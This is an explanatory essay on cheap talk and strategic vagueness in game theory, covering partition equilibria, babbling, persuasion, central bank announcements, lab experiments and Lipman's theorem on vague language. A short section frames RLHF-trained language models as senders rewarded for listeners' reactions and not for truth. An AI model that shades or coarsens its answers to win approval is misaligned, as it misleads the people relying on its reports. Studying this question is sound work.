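# Cheap talk and strategic ambiguity: when vague statements are a sender's rational choice, and whether trained AI models make it

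## What cheap talk is and what counts as a vague statement

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that doesn't itself change the sender's payoff, commits nobody to anything and makes claims that nobody can check. Much ordinary conversation and professional advice comes close to this. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will reveal only roughly where the truth lies. The question now arises whether AI systems do the same, because developers train many of them partly on how people react to their answers.

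Suppose an adviser sells stakes in a private fund that publishes no accounts. The adviser, who knows how the fund did last year, is the *sender*, and the client, who doesn't, is the *receiver*. The fund's result is the *state*, the fact that only the sender knows. What the adviser says about it is the *message*, and the amount the client then invests is the *action*. The adviser earns a commission on that amount. Suppose that, given last year's result, the client would do best to invest $10,000, but the adviser would most like them to invest $15,000 (and no more, because a client who loses too much will leave). The $5,000 gap is the adviser's *bias*, usually written *b*.

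Many models express this with two formulas. Let θ be the state, measured as the receiver's ideal action, and let a be the action the receiver takes. The receiver's payoff is −(θ − a)² and the sender's is −(θ + b − a)², where b is how far the sender's ideal action is from the receiver's. Each therefore loses the square of the distance between the action taken and their own ideal action.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". Costless means the words themselves change nobody's payoff. Nonbinding means a client may ignore an adviser's advice, and the adviser need not act on it either. Nonverifiable means no auditor or court can establish whether the claim was true. A real adviser who invents a figure risks a lawsuit, so real advice is only approximately cheap talk.

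Cheap talk still matters because the listener's response to it affects payoffs, even though the words have no direct effect. A client who believes a wrong message invests the wrong sum, and that can hurt the adviser too. Farrell and Rabin think that people who dismiss cheap talk as worthless have missed this indirect effect.

### Signals, proof and commitment

Some messages are credible because they are expensive to send. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are. Some would produce 1 and others 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive applicant would be left with 0.5 after buying the education, so they skip it and take 1. A more productive applicant is left with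 1.25, so they buy it. Education then separates the two groups, even though in this example it makes nobody more productive. This is *costly signalling*, and it works only because the signal is cheaper for the more productive applicants. A free claim to be productive would not separate the groups, because everyone would make it.

Other facts can be proved. An adviser with audited accounts can show them or withhold them, but cannot change the numbers. Economists call this *disclosure*, meaning that the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of direct communication model either disclosure or cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything, whatever the facts are. Proof can also work in only one direction. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that a pianist can prove she plays at least as well as she is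 playing now, but not that she plays no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose.

A sender may also be able to make a *commitment*, which means fixing a reporting rule before learning the state and then having to follow it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone with no evidence and convict 30 with perfect evidence. The prosecutor does best with a cruder investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts at even odds. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor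 designed the investigation.

The prosecutor's advantage depends on having to report whatever the investigation finds. A prosecutor who could simply assert guilt would do so in every case, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everybody. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives schools as a real-world example of such commitment, since their grading policies are public and apply to many students.

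*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) fits cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion with commitment into a single framework. It predicts that commitment helps the receiver learn more when messages are unverifiable, but less when they are verifiable. In the courtroom case, if the prosecutor can only make assertions, the judge learns nothing without commitment and something with it. But if the prosecutor holds proof whenever the defendant is guilty, he will produce it, and the judge will treat its absence as a sign of innocence. Every verdict is then correct, and a commitment to the cruder investigation would make the judge worse informed.

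### When talk can inform

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that neither player would want to change alone. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) formally states three conditions for an equilibrium in a cheap-talk game. In every state, the sender picks the message that leads to the action the sender likes best. The receiver takes the best action given what they believe each message implies about the state. That belief is correct, given how the sender uses the message.

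Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with Sally, a job applicant. Her ability is high or low with equal probability, and only she knows which. The employer can give her a demanding job or an undemanding one. In each cell below, Sally's payoff comes first and the employer's second.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

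Here Sally can reveal her ability just by stating it. A low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, so she has no reason to claim high ability, and the employer can safely believe whatever she says. This is an equilibrium of *full revelation*, meaning that the receiver can work out the exact state from the message.

Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and that nobody can easily monitor performance in it. Only one number changes:

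| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally now wants the demanding job whatever her ability. If any sentence could get it for her, she would say that sentence whether her ability was high or low, so the employer would learn nothing from it. With only the even odds to go on, the employer expects an average of 1.5 from the undemanding job and 0.5 from the demanding one, and so gives Sally the undemanding job. This is bad for the employer and worse for a high-ability Sally, who is telling the truth but cannot convince the employer.

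Sobel states the general rule that, leaving aside ties, cheap talk cannot change what the receiver does if the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state. This rule applies to an adviser who wants the client to invest as much as possible regardless of how the fund performed.

The rule has an exception when the sender can talk about more than one thing. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to buy one of them and does not care which. The statement "The first is better than the second" is credible because the seller gains nothing by reversing the order, whereas "Both are excellent" would be worthless. In the worked example, where the buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the buyer better off.

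### Why babbling is always possible

The game in the first table, where honest talk works, also has another equilibrium. In it, the employer ignores everything Sally says and always gives her the undemanding job. Her words then make no difference, so she may as well choose them without regard to her ability. If she does, the employer learns nothing from them and is right to ignore them. This is *babbling*, an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the receiver disregards them. By the same argument, every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when both sides want exactly the same thing.

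The theory also doesn't determine which words carry the information. Farrell and Rabin note that Sally could say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, provided the employer knows the code. They still regard babbling in the first table as absurd, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In that game, the answer gives them no reason to doubt her. This is a plausible view of how people listen, but it is an addition to the theory, since equilibrium alone shows only that talk can inform.

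When the sender's interests overlap with the receiver's but don't fully match them, communication falls between babbling and full revelation. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender then reveals only which interval the state lies in, a pattern known as a *partition equilibrium*.

### Eight answers to one question

"Between 5 and 10 percent" and "a weak year" are imprecise in different ways, and people often confuse the two kinds with each other and with hedging or dodging. Suppose the client asks how the fund did last year, and the adviser knows it lost 8 percent.

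| Kind of answer | What the adviser might say |
|---|---|
| Exact | "It lost 8 percent." |
| Coarse | "It lost between 5 and 10 percent." |
| Vague | "It had a weak year." |
| Hedged | "It may have lost something like 8 percent." |
| Evasive | "The managers have thirty years' experience." |
| Silent | Nothing |
| Misleading but true | "It has made money in nine of the past ten years." |
| False | "It gained 8 percent." |

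A *coarse* message covers many states but has a sharp boundary. The adviser's range, for example, includes a loss of 9.9 percent but not one of 10.1 percent. A *vague* message has no sharp boundary. *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) illustrates the difference with height. "Above six feet" is less informative than "6 foot 2", but it is not vague, because it picks out a definite set of people. "Tall" is vague because it doesn't pick out a definite set.

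The usual test for vagueness is whether a term leads to the sorites paradox. A person ten feet high is tall, and a tall person made a thousandth of an inch shorter is still tall. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that someone one inch high is tall. "A weak year" is vague in the same way. If a year with a loss of 8 percent is weak, so is one with a loss of 7.99 percent, and enough such steps lead to the conclusion that a year with a large gain is weak.

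A phrase can sound vague and still be used precisely. If the adviser says "a weak year" after every loss of between 5 and 10 percent and at no other time, a client who knows this learns exactly what the coarse answer would have revealed. In a game-theoretic model, any sender who follows a fixed rule from states to messages is precise in this sense. Lipman tentatively goes further and doubts that words mean anything apart from their use. Égré and Spector object that this erases the difference between using a vague word and using a word vaguely, and Lipman accepts that it does.

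Most formal results about "vagueness" concern coarse messages, while most of the examples that people find natural involve vague words. The term *strategic vagueness* covers both when the sender is imprecise because of how the receiver will respond, rather than because the sender is unsure.

A *hedge* weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. An adviser who had only heard a rumour about the fund would be right to say it "may have lost something like 8 percent". The adviser here knows the figure but says the same thing, so the client cannot tell from the wording alone which kind of adviser is speaking. *Evasion* is a reply that does not answer the question. It differs from silence mainly in that the client may not notice the lack of an answer.

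The statement about nine good years is literally true, but it suggests that last year was one of them. Whether it misleads the client depends on how the client interprets messages. A *credulous receiver* takes them at face value. A *calibrated receiver* has learned what each message implies about the state, corrects for the sender's bias, and will wonder why the adviser answered a question about one year with a figure about ten.

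Only the last answer in the table is a lie, and even that answer does not count as one in the basic cheap-talk model. Messages in that model get their meaning entirely from how the players use them in equilibrium, as Sobel notes, so a message like "swordfish" cannot be false. A statement can be a lie only if both sides already share a language.

### Language models as senders

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word. After this stage it can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions well. Much of the later training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) for each, and shifts towards those that scored higher. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.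 In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people's judgements. Raters compare different answers to the same question, developers train a second model to predict which answers the raters prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Because a rating is a listener's response to a message, RLHF gives a language model something like a sender's payoff, which depends on how the receiver reacts to an answer and only indirectly on whether the answer is true.

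## How a conflict of interest makes honest messages coarse

Crawford and Sobel proved their result for a wide class of preferences, but a simple case shows how it works. In this case, every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and both sides have the squared losses given earlier.

In the fund example, suppose the client's best investment could be any amount from nothing to $50,000, and let 1 stand for $50,000. If b is 0.12, the adviser always wants the client to invest $6,000 more than is best for the client, and both of them know this.

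### Why the client cannot trust an exact figure

Suppose the client believes whatever figure the adviser names. When the right investment is 0.40, the adviser would like 0.52 and so says 0.52. A client who learns of this habit will subtract 0.12 from every figure. The adviser then has to say 0.64 to get 0.52, and the client has to subtract 0.24. Each correction leads to a larger exaggeration, until the figures cluster at the top of the scale and the client learns very little from them.

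Changing the wording of the messages would not help. If the adviser's messages let the client work out the exact state, some message would lead the client to invest 0.52, and the adviser would rather send that one when the state is 0.40. With any bias above zero, the adviser has the same incentive to misreport in every other state below 1, so full revelation is not an equilibrium.

This argument works only if states can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0, an honest sender gets an action 3/16 below their ideal, while one who claims 1/4 gets an action only 1/16 above it, so the sender would lie here too. But if the bias were below 1/8, even the smallest lie would move the action further from the sender's ideal than honesty would, and the sender would tell the truth. A sender with a small bias can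 therefore be honest when the gaps between states are large enough.

### Why the client can trust a range

Now suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", and the client takes these to mean the lower and upper halves of the scale. The client's best response is to invest the average of each half, which is 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". The adviser prefers 0.75 whenever their ideal investment is above 0.50, which happens in every state above 0.38.

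The client will then discover that "low" means below 0.38, and will move the two investments to 0.19 and 0.69. The point halfway between them is now 0.44, so the adviser says "high" in every state above 0.32. The boundary keeps falling, to 0.29 and then 0.275, with each drop half the size of the previous one, and converges to 0.26.

With the boundary at 0.26, the client invests 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the state is 0.26, the adviser would like 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. The adviser prefers 0.13 in any lower state and 0.63 in any higher one. Neither side wants to change, so this is an equilibrium, and the client can believe both statements.

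In dollars, "low" leads to an investment of $6,500 and "high" to one of $31,500. Suppose an adviser knows that the right amount is $8,000 but wants the client to invest $14,000. Saying "low" leaves the investment $7,500 below what the adviser wants, while saying "high" puts it $17,500 above. The adviser would like to exaggerate by a few thousand dollars, but the client responds to only two statements, and switching from "low" to "high" raises the investment by $25,000, so the adviser does better by saying "low".

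The same reasoning works for any number of intervals. Let one interval run from x to y and the next from y to z. The client invests (x + y)/2 in the lower interval and (y + z)/2 in the upper one. At the boundary y the adviser wants y + b, and is indifferent only if that lies exactly halfway between the two investments:

y + b = ½ [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.12, the difference is 0.48, which is why the intervals have lengths 0.26 and 0.74. The adviser's messages are most precise at the low end of the scale, where they go against the adviser's interest in a large investment.

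This also limits how many intervals can fit. If the lowest has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1, or equivalently N < ½ (1 + √(1 + 2/b))

Two intervals require b to be below 1/4. At 1/4 and above, only babbling is left.

| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Shortest interval | Longest interval |
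|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a slight conflict of interest removes most of the detail from the adviser's messages. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser wants the client to invest just $500 too much, but can send at most seven messages with different meanings, and the highest one covers a range of more than $13,000.

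Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of this game, the states that lead to any one investment form an unbroken interval, because the adviser wants a larger investment in a higher state. Neighbouring investments must also be at least 2b apart. The point halfway between them is b above the boundary between their intervals, and the lower investment cannot be above that boundary, so half the gap is at least b. Only a limited number of investments can therefore fit between 0 and 1.

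The result concerns how much the client learns, and almost any wording is compatible with it. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of experiments that shares the title *Strategic Information Transmission*, discuss what a sender in the top interval would say. "The state is between 0.26 and 1" would be true but stilted. The sender might just say "the state is 1" throughout that interval. A client who knows this learns exactly as much, although nearly every such statement is literally false. Counting imprecise words would miss this kind of strategic vagueness, because the sender conveys coarse information in exact words.

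### What the vagueness costs

If the client knows only that the state lies in an interval of length d, the average squared error of their investment is d²/12. The average for the two intervals in the example, weighted by how often each occurs, is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. Under babbling, the interval is the whole scale, so the error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The adviser loses the same amount plus b², which is 0.0144 here. The client's investment is right on average, so it averages 0.12 less than the adviser would like, whatever they say to each other.

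| | Client's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full revelation | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Partition with a boundary at 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.098 |

The adviser would do best under full revelation, and the partition more than triples the adviser's average loss. The client knows exactly what "low" and "high" mean, so the vagueness does not deceive them. The adviser is vague because the client would have good reason to distrust anything more exact, and that distrust leaves both of them worse off.

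An adviser who could commit in advance to reporting the exact state would do so. The loss of b² arises under every reporting rule, so no rule could leave the adviser better off than honesty. (The prosecutor in the earlier example wanted commitment for the opposite purpose, to reveal less.) But without some way to enforce it, a promise of honesty is itself cheap talk. Once the adviser knows that the state is 0.40, the adviser has a reason to report 0.52, because a client who trusts the promise will believe it.

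Vagueness does help the adviser in some states. When the state is 0.51, "high" produces an investment of 0.63, exactly what the adviser wants. But when the state is 1, the adviser wants 1.12 and still gets 0.63. The adviser cannot get the first result without the second, because "high" has to cover both states.

A single direct message can achieve no more than the partition here, but Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed in *Noisy talk* that some random noise in the channel can improve on it.

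### Which equilibrium to expect

With a bias of 0.12, the partition and babbling are both equilibria. With a bias of 0.01, there are seven equilibria, one for each number of intervals from one to seven. Wolitzky notes that the original proof that no number is skipped contained an error, which Kandori and Kono corrected in 2019. The theory thus gives the most the client can learn, but it does not by itself show that the two sides will reach that maximum.

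Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals, partly because, before the sender learns the state, both sides expect to do best in it. In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) did not find this compelling, because senders in different states disagree about which equilibrium is better. In the example, an adviser who knows that the state is 0.38 would like an investment of 0.50, and so prefers babbling, which leads to 0.50, to the partition, which leads to 0.63.

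Chen and colleagues proposed a different test, which they call *no incentive to separate*. An equilibrium passes if a sender in the lowest state does at least as well in it as they would if they could prove the state. In state 0 the adviser would like an investment of 0.12, and proving the state would lead to an investment of 0, which misses by 0.12. Babbling leads to 0.50, which misses by 0.38, so it fails the test. The partition leads to 0.13, which misses by 0.01, so it passes.

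In the uniform case, an equilibrium passes exactly when its lowest interval is no longer than 4b. If that interval is longer, another one fits below it. So only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes, and babbling passes only when it is the only equilibrium.

The adviser normally wants the client to think the state is higher than it is, so the client should have little trouble believing an adviser who admits that it is as low as it could be. Chen and colleagues support this intuition with two slightly altered versions of the game. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes everything. In the other, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As these changes shrink towards zero, the equilibria that remain pass the test, provided that senders in higher states never send lower messages. Without that condition,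 any equilibrium in a version with finitely many states can survive the introduction of honest and credulous players.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) uses a different argument to arrive at a single informative equilibrium. It also assumes that higher states go with higher messages, and shows that players who keep adjusting to each other's latest behaviour reach that equilibrium. The boundary's move from 0.50 to 0.26 was a small example of this process. There is thus a fairly good case for expecting the most informative equilibrium when words have an agreed order, as "low" and "high" do, and a weaker case when they don't.

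### Central banks and announced ranges

The partition result suggests a defence of central banks, which are often criticised for being vague about their intentions. In *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, Stein (1989) argued that the US Federal Reserve cannot announce its policy goals both precisely and credibly, because it would like to manipulate what people expect. It can still communicate something by announcing ranges that contain its goals.

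*Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich, 1995) describes a similar case with a bank regulator. The regulator knows how much risk it wants banks to take, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the banks want to take 1/24 more. This time the receiver wants the higher action, so the intervals get shorter towards the top of the scale. The regulator can credibly say that its target is low (0 to 1/2), medium (1/2 to 5/6) or high (5/6 to 1). It would like to understate its target slightly to offset the banks' appetite for risk, but not by a whole category.

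Congressman Henry Gonzalez had called for the Federal Reserve to videotape its policy meetings. Haubrich expected the tapes to contain the same vague language as the official statements, because a camera would not change the Fed's reasons for being vague. To get more precise announcements, reformers would have to bring the two sides' interests closer together or give the agency a credible way to commit itself.

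But Haubrich also gave reasons why the argument might fail in practice. Suppose the regulator's target is 2/3. If it announces "medium", the banks guess 2/3, add their 1/24 and choose a risk level of 17/24. The regulator might instead announce an unusual range, from 5/12 to 5/6. Banks that took this literally would guess 5/8, add 1/24 and choose the regulator's target of 2/3. Banks that noticed the regulator had shifted the range would correct for it, the regulator would shift it further, and the same spiral that makes exact figures useless would make ranges useless too.

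The equilibrium holds only if the banks' response to such a range does not tempt the regulator to announce one. They might read it as "medium", or take it as a sign that something is badly wrong and become far more cautious than the regulator wants. Either reaction is conceivable from a single bank. But when many banks want different amounts of extra risk, their reactions may average out, so that a small change in wording produces a small change in overall behaviour. The regulator can then fine-tune its wording, and communication breaks down. Haubrich took both objections from the economist John Conlon and called cheap talk an "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" justification for imprecise announcements. The large-audience objection is more serious for Stein's application because a central bank speaks to an entire economy.

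### What people do in the laboratory

Data from real advisers and central banks can hardly show whether a conflict of interest makes messages coarser, because researchers rarely know the true state or the size of the bias, both of which they can set in an experiment. According to Blume, Lai and Lim, the first direct test was by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, who used four states and four actions and let senders name any unbroken range of states. When interests were closer, messages carried more information and receivers earned more. For the larger conflicts, however, no equilibrium could account for the players' behavior.

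*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports a larger and sharper test, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender could send one of these numbers, or pick several and let the computer send one of them at random. The receiver saw the number sent and chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action equalled the secret number, and senders earned most when it exceeded the secret number by the bias. Both sides saw the payoffs, and no two people played each other twice.

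The four biases were 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4. Because the states are two units apart, full revelation is an equilibrium at the smallest bias, for the same reason as in Wolitzky's four-state example. At the largest bias, the only equilibrium is babbling. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with the observed results. A correlation of 1 means two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

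| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | State and message (predicted / actual) | Message and action (predicted / actual) | State and action (predicted / actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Full revelation | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1 and 3 together; 5, 7 and 9 together | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 alone; 3, 5, 7 and 9 together | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
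| 4 | Babbling | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, every correlation fell as the bias grew. But except at the smallest bias, the senders' messages carried more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, and the receivers relied on them more than that equilibrium predicts. Economists call this *overcommunication*.

The results at a bias of 4 are the most telling, because every message there should be worthless. Senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, but the secret number averaged about 6.0 after a "9" and only 2.9 after a "1", so receivers could learn something from the messages. Most receivers used this information poorly, and overcommunication left receivers worse off on average. They averaged 65.8 points, but would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring the messages and choosing 5 every time. Senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 under babbling.

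Blume, Lai and Lim describe a similar cost in a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz. Sellers who knew the quality of an asset could make unverifiable claims about it to buyers. The claims increased trade, but largely because gullible buyers bid too much, often more than the asset was worth.

Cai and Wang's senders also seem to have preferred exaggeration to imprecision. In a follow-up session, receivers saw a message such as "7 or 9" exactly as the sender wrote it. Senders used such combinations in only 157 of 496 rounds and otherwise named a single number. The experiments therefore give much stronger support to the prediction that conflict makes messages less informative than to the idea that people respond to conflict by speaking in ranges.

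Overcommunication may occur because receivers defer to an expert. To test this, Cai and Wang ran another session in which they made senders less authoritative by showing them the correct number only nine times in ten and a randomly drawn number otherwise. Overcommunication was about as strong as before. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found overcommunication among Taiwanese players, in games with three states and with five.

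### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In equilibrium, each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy. In *level-k* models, people start from some simple behaviour and reason only a few steps beyond it. In Cai and Wang's version, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender assumes that the receiver is credulous and adds the bias to the true number, as far as the scale allows. A level-1 receiver expects this and corrects for it. A level-2 sender anticipates that correction and says "9" in every state. A level-2 receiver expects a constant "9" and ignores it.

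Cai and Wang classified 32 people who had played 31 rounds at a bias of 4. They assigned a person to a type if more than 60 percent of that person's choices matched it.

| Type | Sender's message in states 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Senders of this type | Receiver's action after messages 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Receivers of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3 |
| Level 1 | 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 7 | 3 |
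| Level 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 10 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 11 |
| Best reply to how others actually played | 7, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 9 |
| Unclassified | | 8 | | 6 |

This explains how lies can carry information. A level-1 sender who says "5" is lying, but says it only when the number is 1. Across all the rounds at this bias, the secret number was 1 after 44 percent of the "5" messages, and lower on average after a "5" than after a "3". In equilibrium there would be no such traces of honest reporting, because both sides would follow the chain of reasoning to its end.

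Cai and Wang calculated that, given how receivers behaved, a truthful (level-0) sender would earn 22.8 points a round on average and a level-1 sender 46.1. A receiver who believed every message would earn 58.2, while one who responded as well as possible to the senders' actual habits would earn 76.6. Only some of the players, therefore, came close to the theory's ideal of a calibrated receiver.

Blume, Lai and Lim report further support from Wang, Spezio and Camerer, who tracked senders' eyes in a five-state version of the game. Senders looked disproportionately at the payoffs for the true state, as expected if their reasoning starts from the truth. Their pupils also widened more around the time they sent a more deceptive message. That could be a sign of guilt or mental effort, so a dislike of lying may also play a part. The survey also covers experiments by Wood, who estimated that limited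 reasoning and a preference for honesty both contribute to overcommunication, but that limited reasoning matters more.

The level-k account is plausible, but Cai and Wang's data do not establish it on their own. Its fit depends on assumptions about the people who match no type. The observed correlation between state and message in that session was 0.38. The level-k model gives 0.39 if those people tell the truth half the time and act at random otherwise, but 0.53 if they switch between level 0 and level 1. A rival model, in which people understand each other's behaviour correctly but make random errors when they respond to it, gives 0.33.

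It is also unclear whether experience would eventually bring people to equilibrium. In Cai and Wang's 31-round session, the correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six, so it did not fall towards zero. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle gave players more chance to learn, with more rounds and a running record of what all the senders in the group had done. Their senders became more strategic and their receivers less gullible. But in one of their games, senders in one of the states still got their favourite action every time in the last five of 40 rounds, which does not happen in any equilibrium of that game. A few dozen rounds may be too few, and learning algorithms can play the same game for far longer.

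## When imprecise language helps both sides

In the partition equilibrium, imprecision results from distrust, and both sides would be better off without it. But people also use imprecise terms like "tall" and "a weak year" with friends and colleagues who have no reason to distrust them. Economists looking for a benefit of imprecision that would explain this have found surprisingly little when the two sides want the same thing, and more when they don't.

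### Lipman's puzzle

Lipman proved that when a sender and a receiver have identical payoffs, a vague language never does better than the best precise one. Lipman treats a language as vague if the sender sometimes chooses between words at random. A sender who follows a fixed rule counts as precise, even if having fewer words than states makes some loss of detail unavoidable. This definition captures part of what is vague about "tall", because the taller a person is, the more likely a speaker is to use the word.

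To prove this, suppose the two sides have found the best possible pair of strategies, in which the sender chooses words at random. This vague language amounts to choosing at random among several precise ones, so its payoff is the average of theirs. None of them can beat that average, because the pair is already the best possible, so they must all equal it. The sender can therefore use any one of them without lowering the payoff. By the same argument, the receiver doesn't need to randomize either, and neither player can gain by departing from the resulting pair of strategies.

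In Lipman's example, a driver has to collect a Mr X from an airport where two other people are also waiting. The sender knows Mr X's height but can tell the driver only "tall" or "short". The driver can see who is tallest and who is shortest, but not their exact heights, and gets one guess. The best rule is for the sender to say "tall" whenever Mr X is above the median height. The driver then approaches the tallest person after "tall" and the shortest after "short", and finds Mr X with probability 0.583.

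Lipman compares this with an equilibrium that involves random choice and succeeds with a probability of only about 0.43. In it, one word covers middling heights and the other covers both extremes, so after hearing the second word the driver picks the tallest or the shortest person at random. Only the driver randomizes, and the sender's words have sharp boundaries, so the gap between 0.583 and 0.43 does not measure how much a vague word lowers the chance of success.

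A small calculation shows how choosing between "tall" and "short" at random makes the driver less likely to find Mr X. Suppose heights run from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the sender says "tall" with a probability equal to Mr X's height and "short" otherwise. The driver still does best to approach the tallest person after "tall" and the shortest after "short", but now succeeds only half the time. If Mr X's height is 0.6, he is the tallest of the three with probability 0.36 and the shortest with probability 0.16, so whenever the sender says "short", the driver's chance of finding him is 0.16 instead of 0.36.

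Lipman concludes that standard models leave out whatever makes vague words useful. Several obvious explanations for vagueness fail in these models. If the sender cannot measure height exactly, the best language still draws precise lines between the sender's impressions of height. If "tall" has to mean one thing for a newborn and another for a basketball player, a precise cut-off can vary with the context. Lipman suspects that people's own view of the world is vague, but knows of no model that represents this.

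### Replies to the theorem

In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) define vagueness by what a word means, not by how a speaker uses it. On their account, "around 40 people came" means the number was between 40 − t and 40 + t, where the language doesn't specify t. A listener who considers many values of t will give more weight to numbers near 40, because they fall inside more of the possible ranges.

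In their example, attendance is a multiple of ten from 0 to 80. The speaker has ruled out 0 and 80 and thinks 40 is most likely. The table gives the probability the speaker assigns to each number, and the probability a listener assigns to it after each of two messages.

| Number of people | Speaker | Listener after "between 10 and 70" | Listener after "around 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
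| 30 or 50 (each) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 or 60 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 or 70 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 or 80 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Égré and Spector measure the gap between the speaker's and the listener's beliefs with Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the speaker's probability for each number and q is the listener's. The gap is 0.65 after "around 40" and 0.89 after "between 10 and 70", so the vague message conveys the speaker's beliefs better.

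Which message is better depends on how we measure the gap between the speaker's and listener's beliefs. Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever a message excludes something the speaker thinks possible, so it rules out "between 30 and 50", even though the speaker considers that statement 96 percent likely to be true. If we instead measure the gap as the total probability that the listener puts on the wrong numbers, "between 30 and 50" does better, with a gap of 0.35 compared with 0.44 for "around 40".

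Égré and Spector explain that the example does not contradict Lipman's theorem. A speaker who says "around 40" whenever they hold these beliefs follows a fixed rule, so they count as precise in Lipman's sense. The comparison also leaves out messages that state the probabilities, which would be better than "around 40" if long messages took no extra effort. The reply therefore gives a good reason for a language to contain short vague words, but only if speaking at length takes effort, which Lipman's model does not include. Égré and Spector accept that they would also need to assume this effort to explain why someone who knows that 103 people came says "about a hundred".

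Another reply also assumes rational players, as Lipman does, but looks at what words are literally about. *Vague language and context dependence* (Lim and Wu, 2023) describes two interviewers, Alice and Bob, who assess a job candidate for a committee. Alice scores the candidate's ability and Bob scores personality, each from 0 to 100, and the committee should hire if the total is at least 100. Alice tells Bob whether ability is "high" or "low", and Bob then tells the committee whether personality is "high" or "low".

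Bob's best strategy is to adjust his cut-off to what Alice said. If she said "high", he should call any score above 25 "high", and if she said "low", only a score above 75. A committee that has not heard Alice cannot tell which cut-off Bob used, so his "high" describes personality imprecisely. Yet adjusting the cut-off leads to the right decision 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if Bob always used a cut-off of 50.

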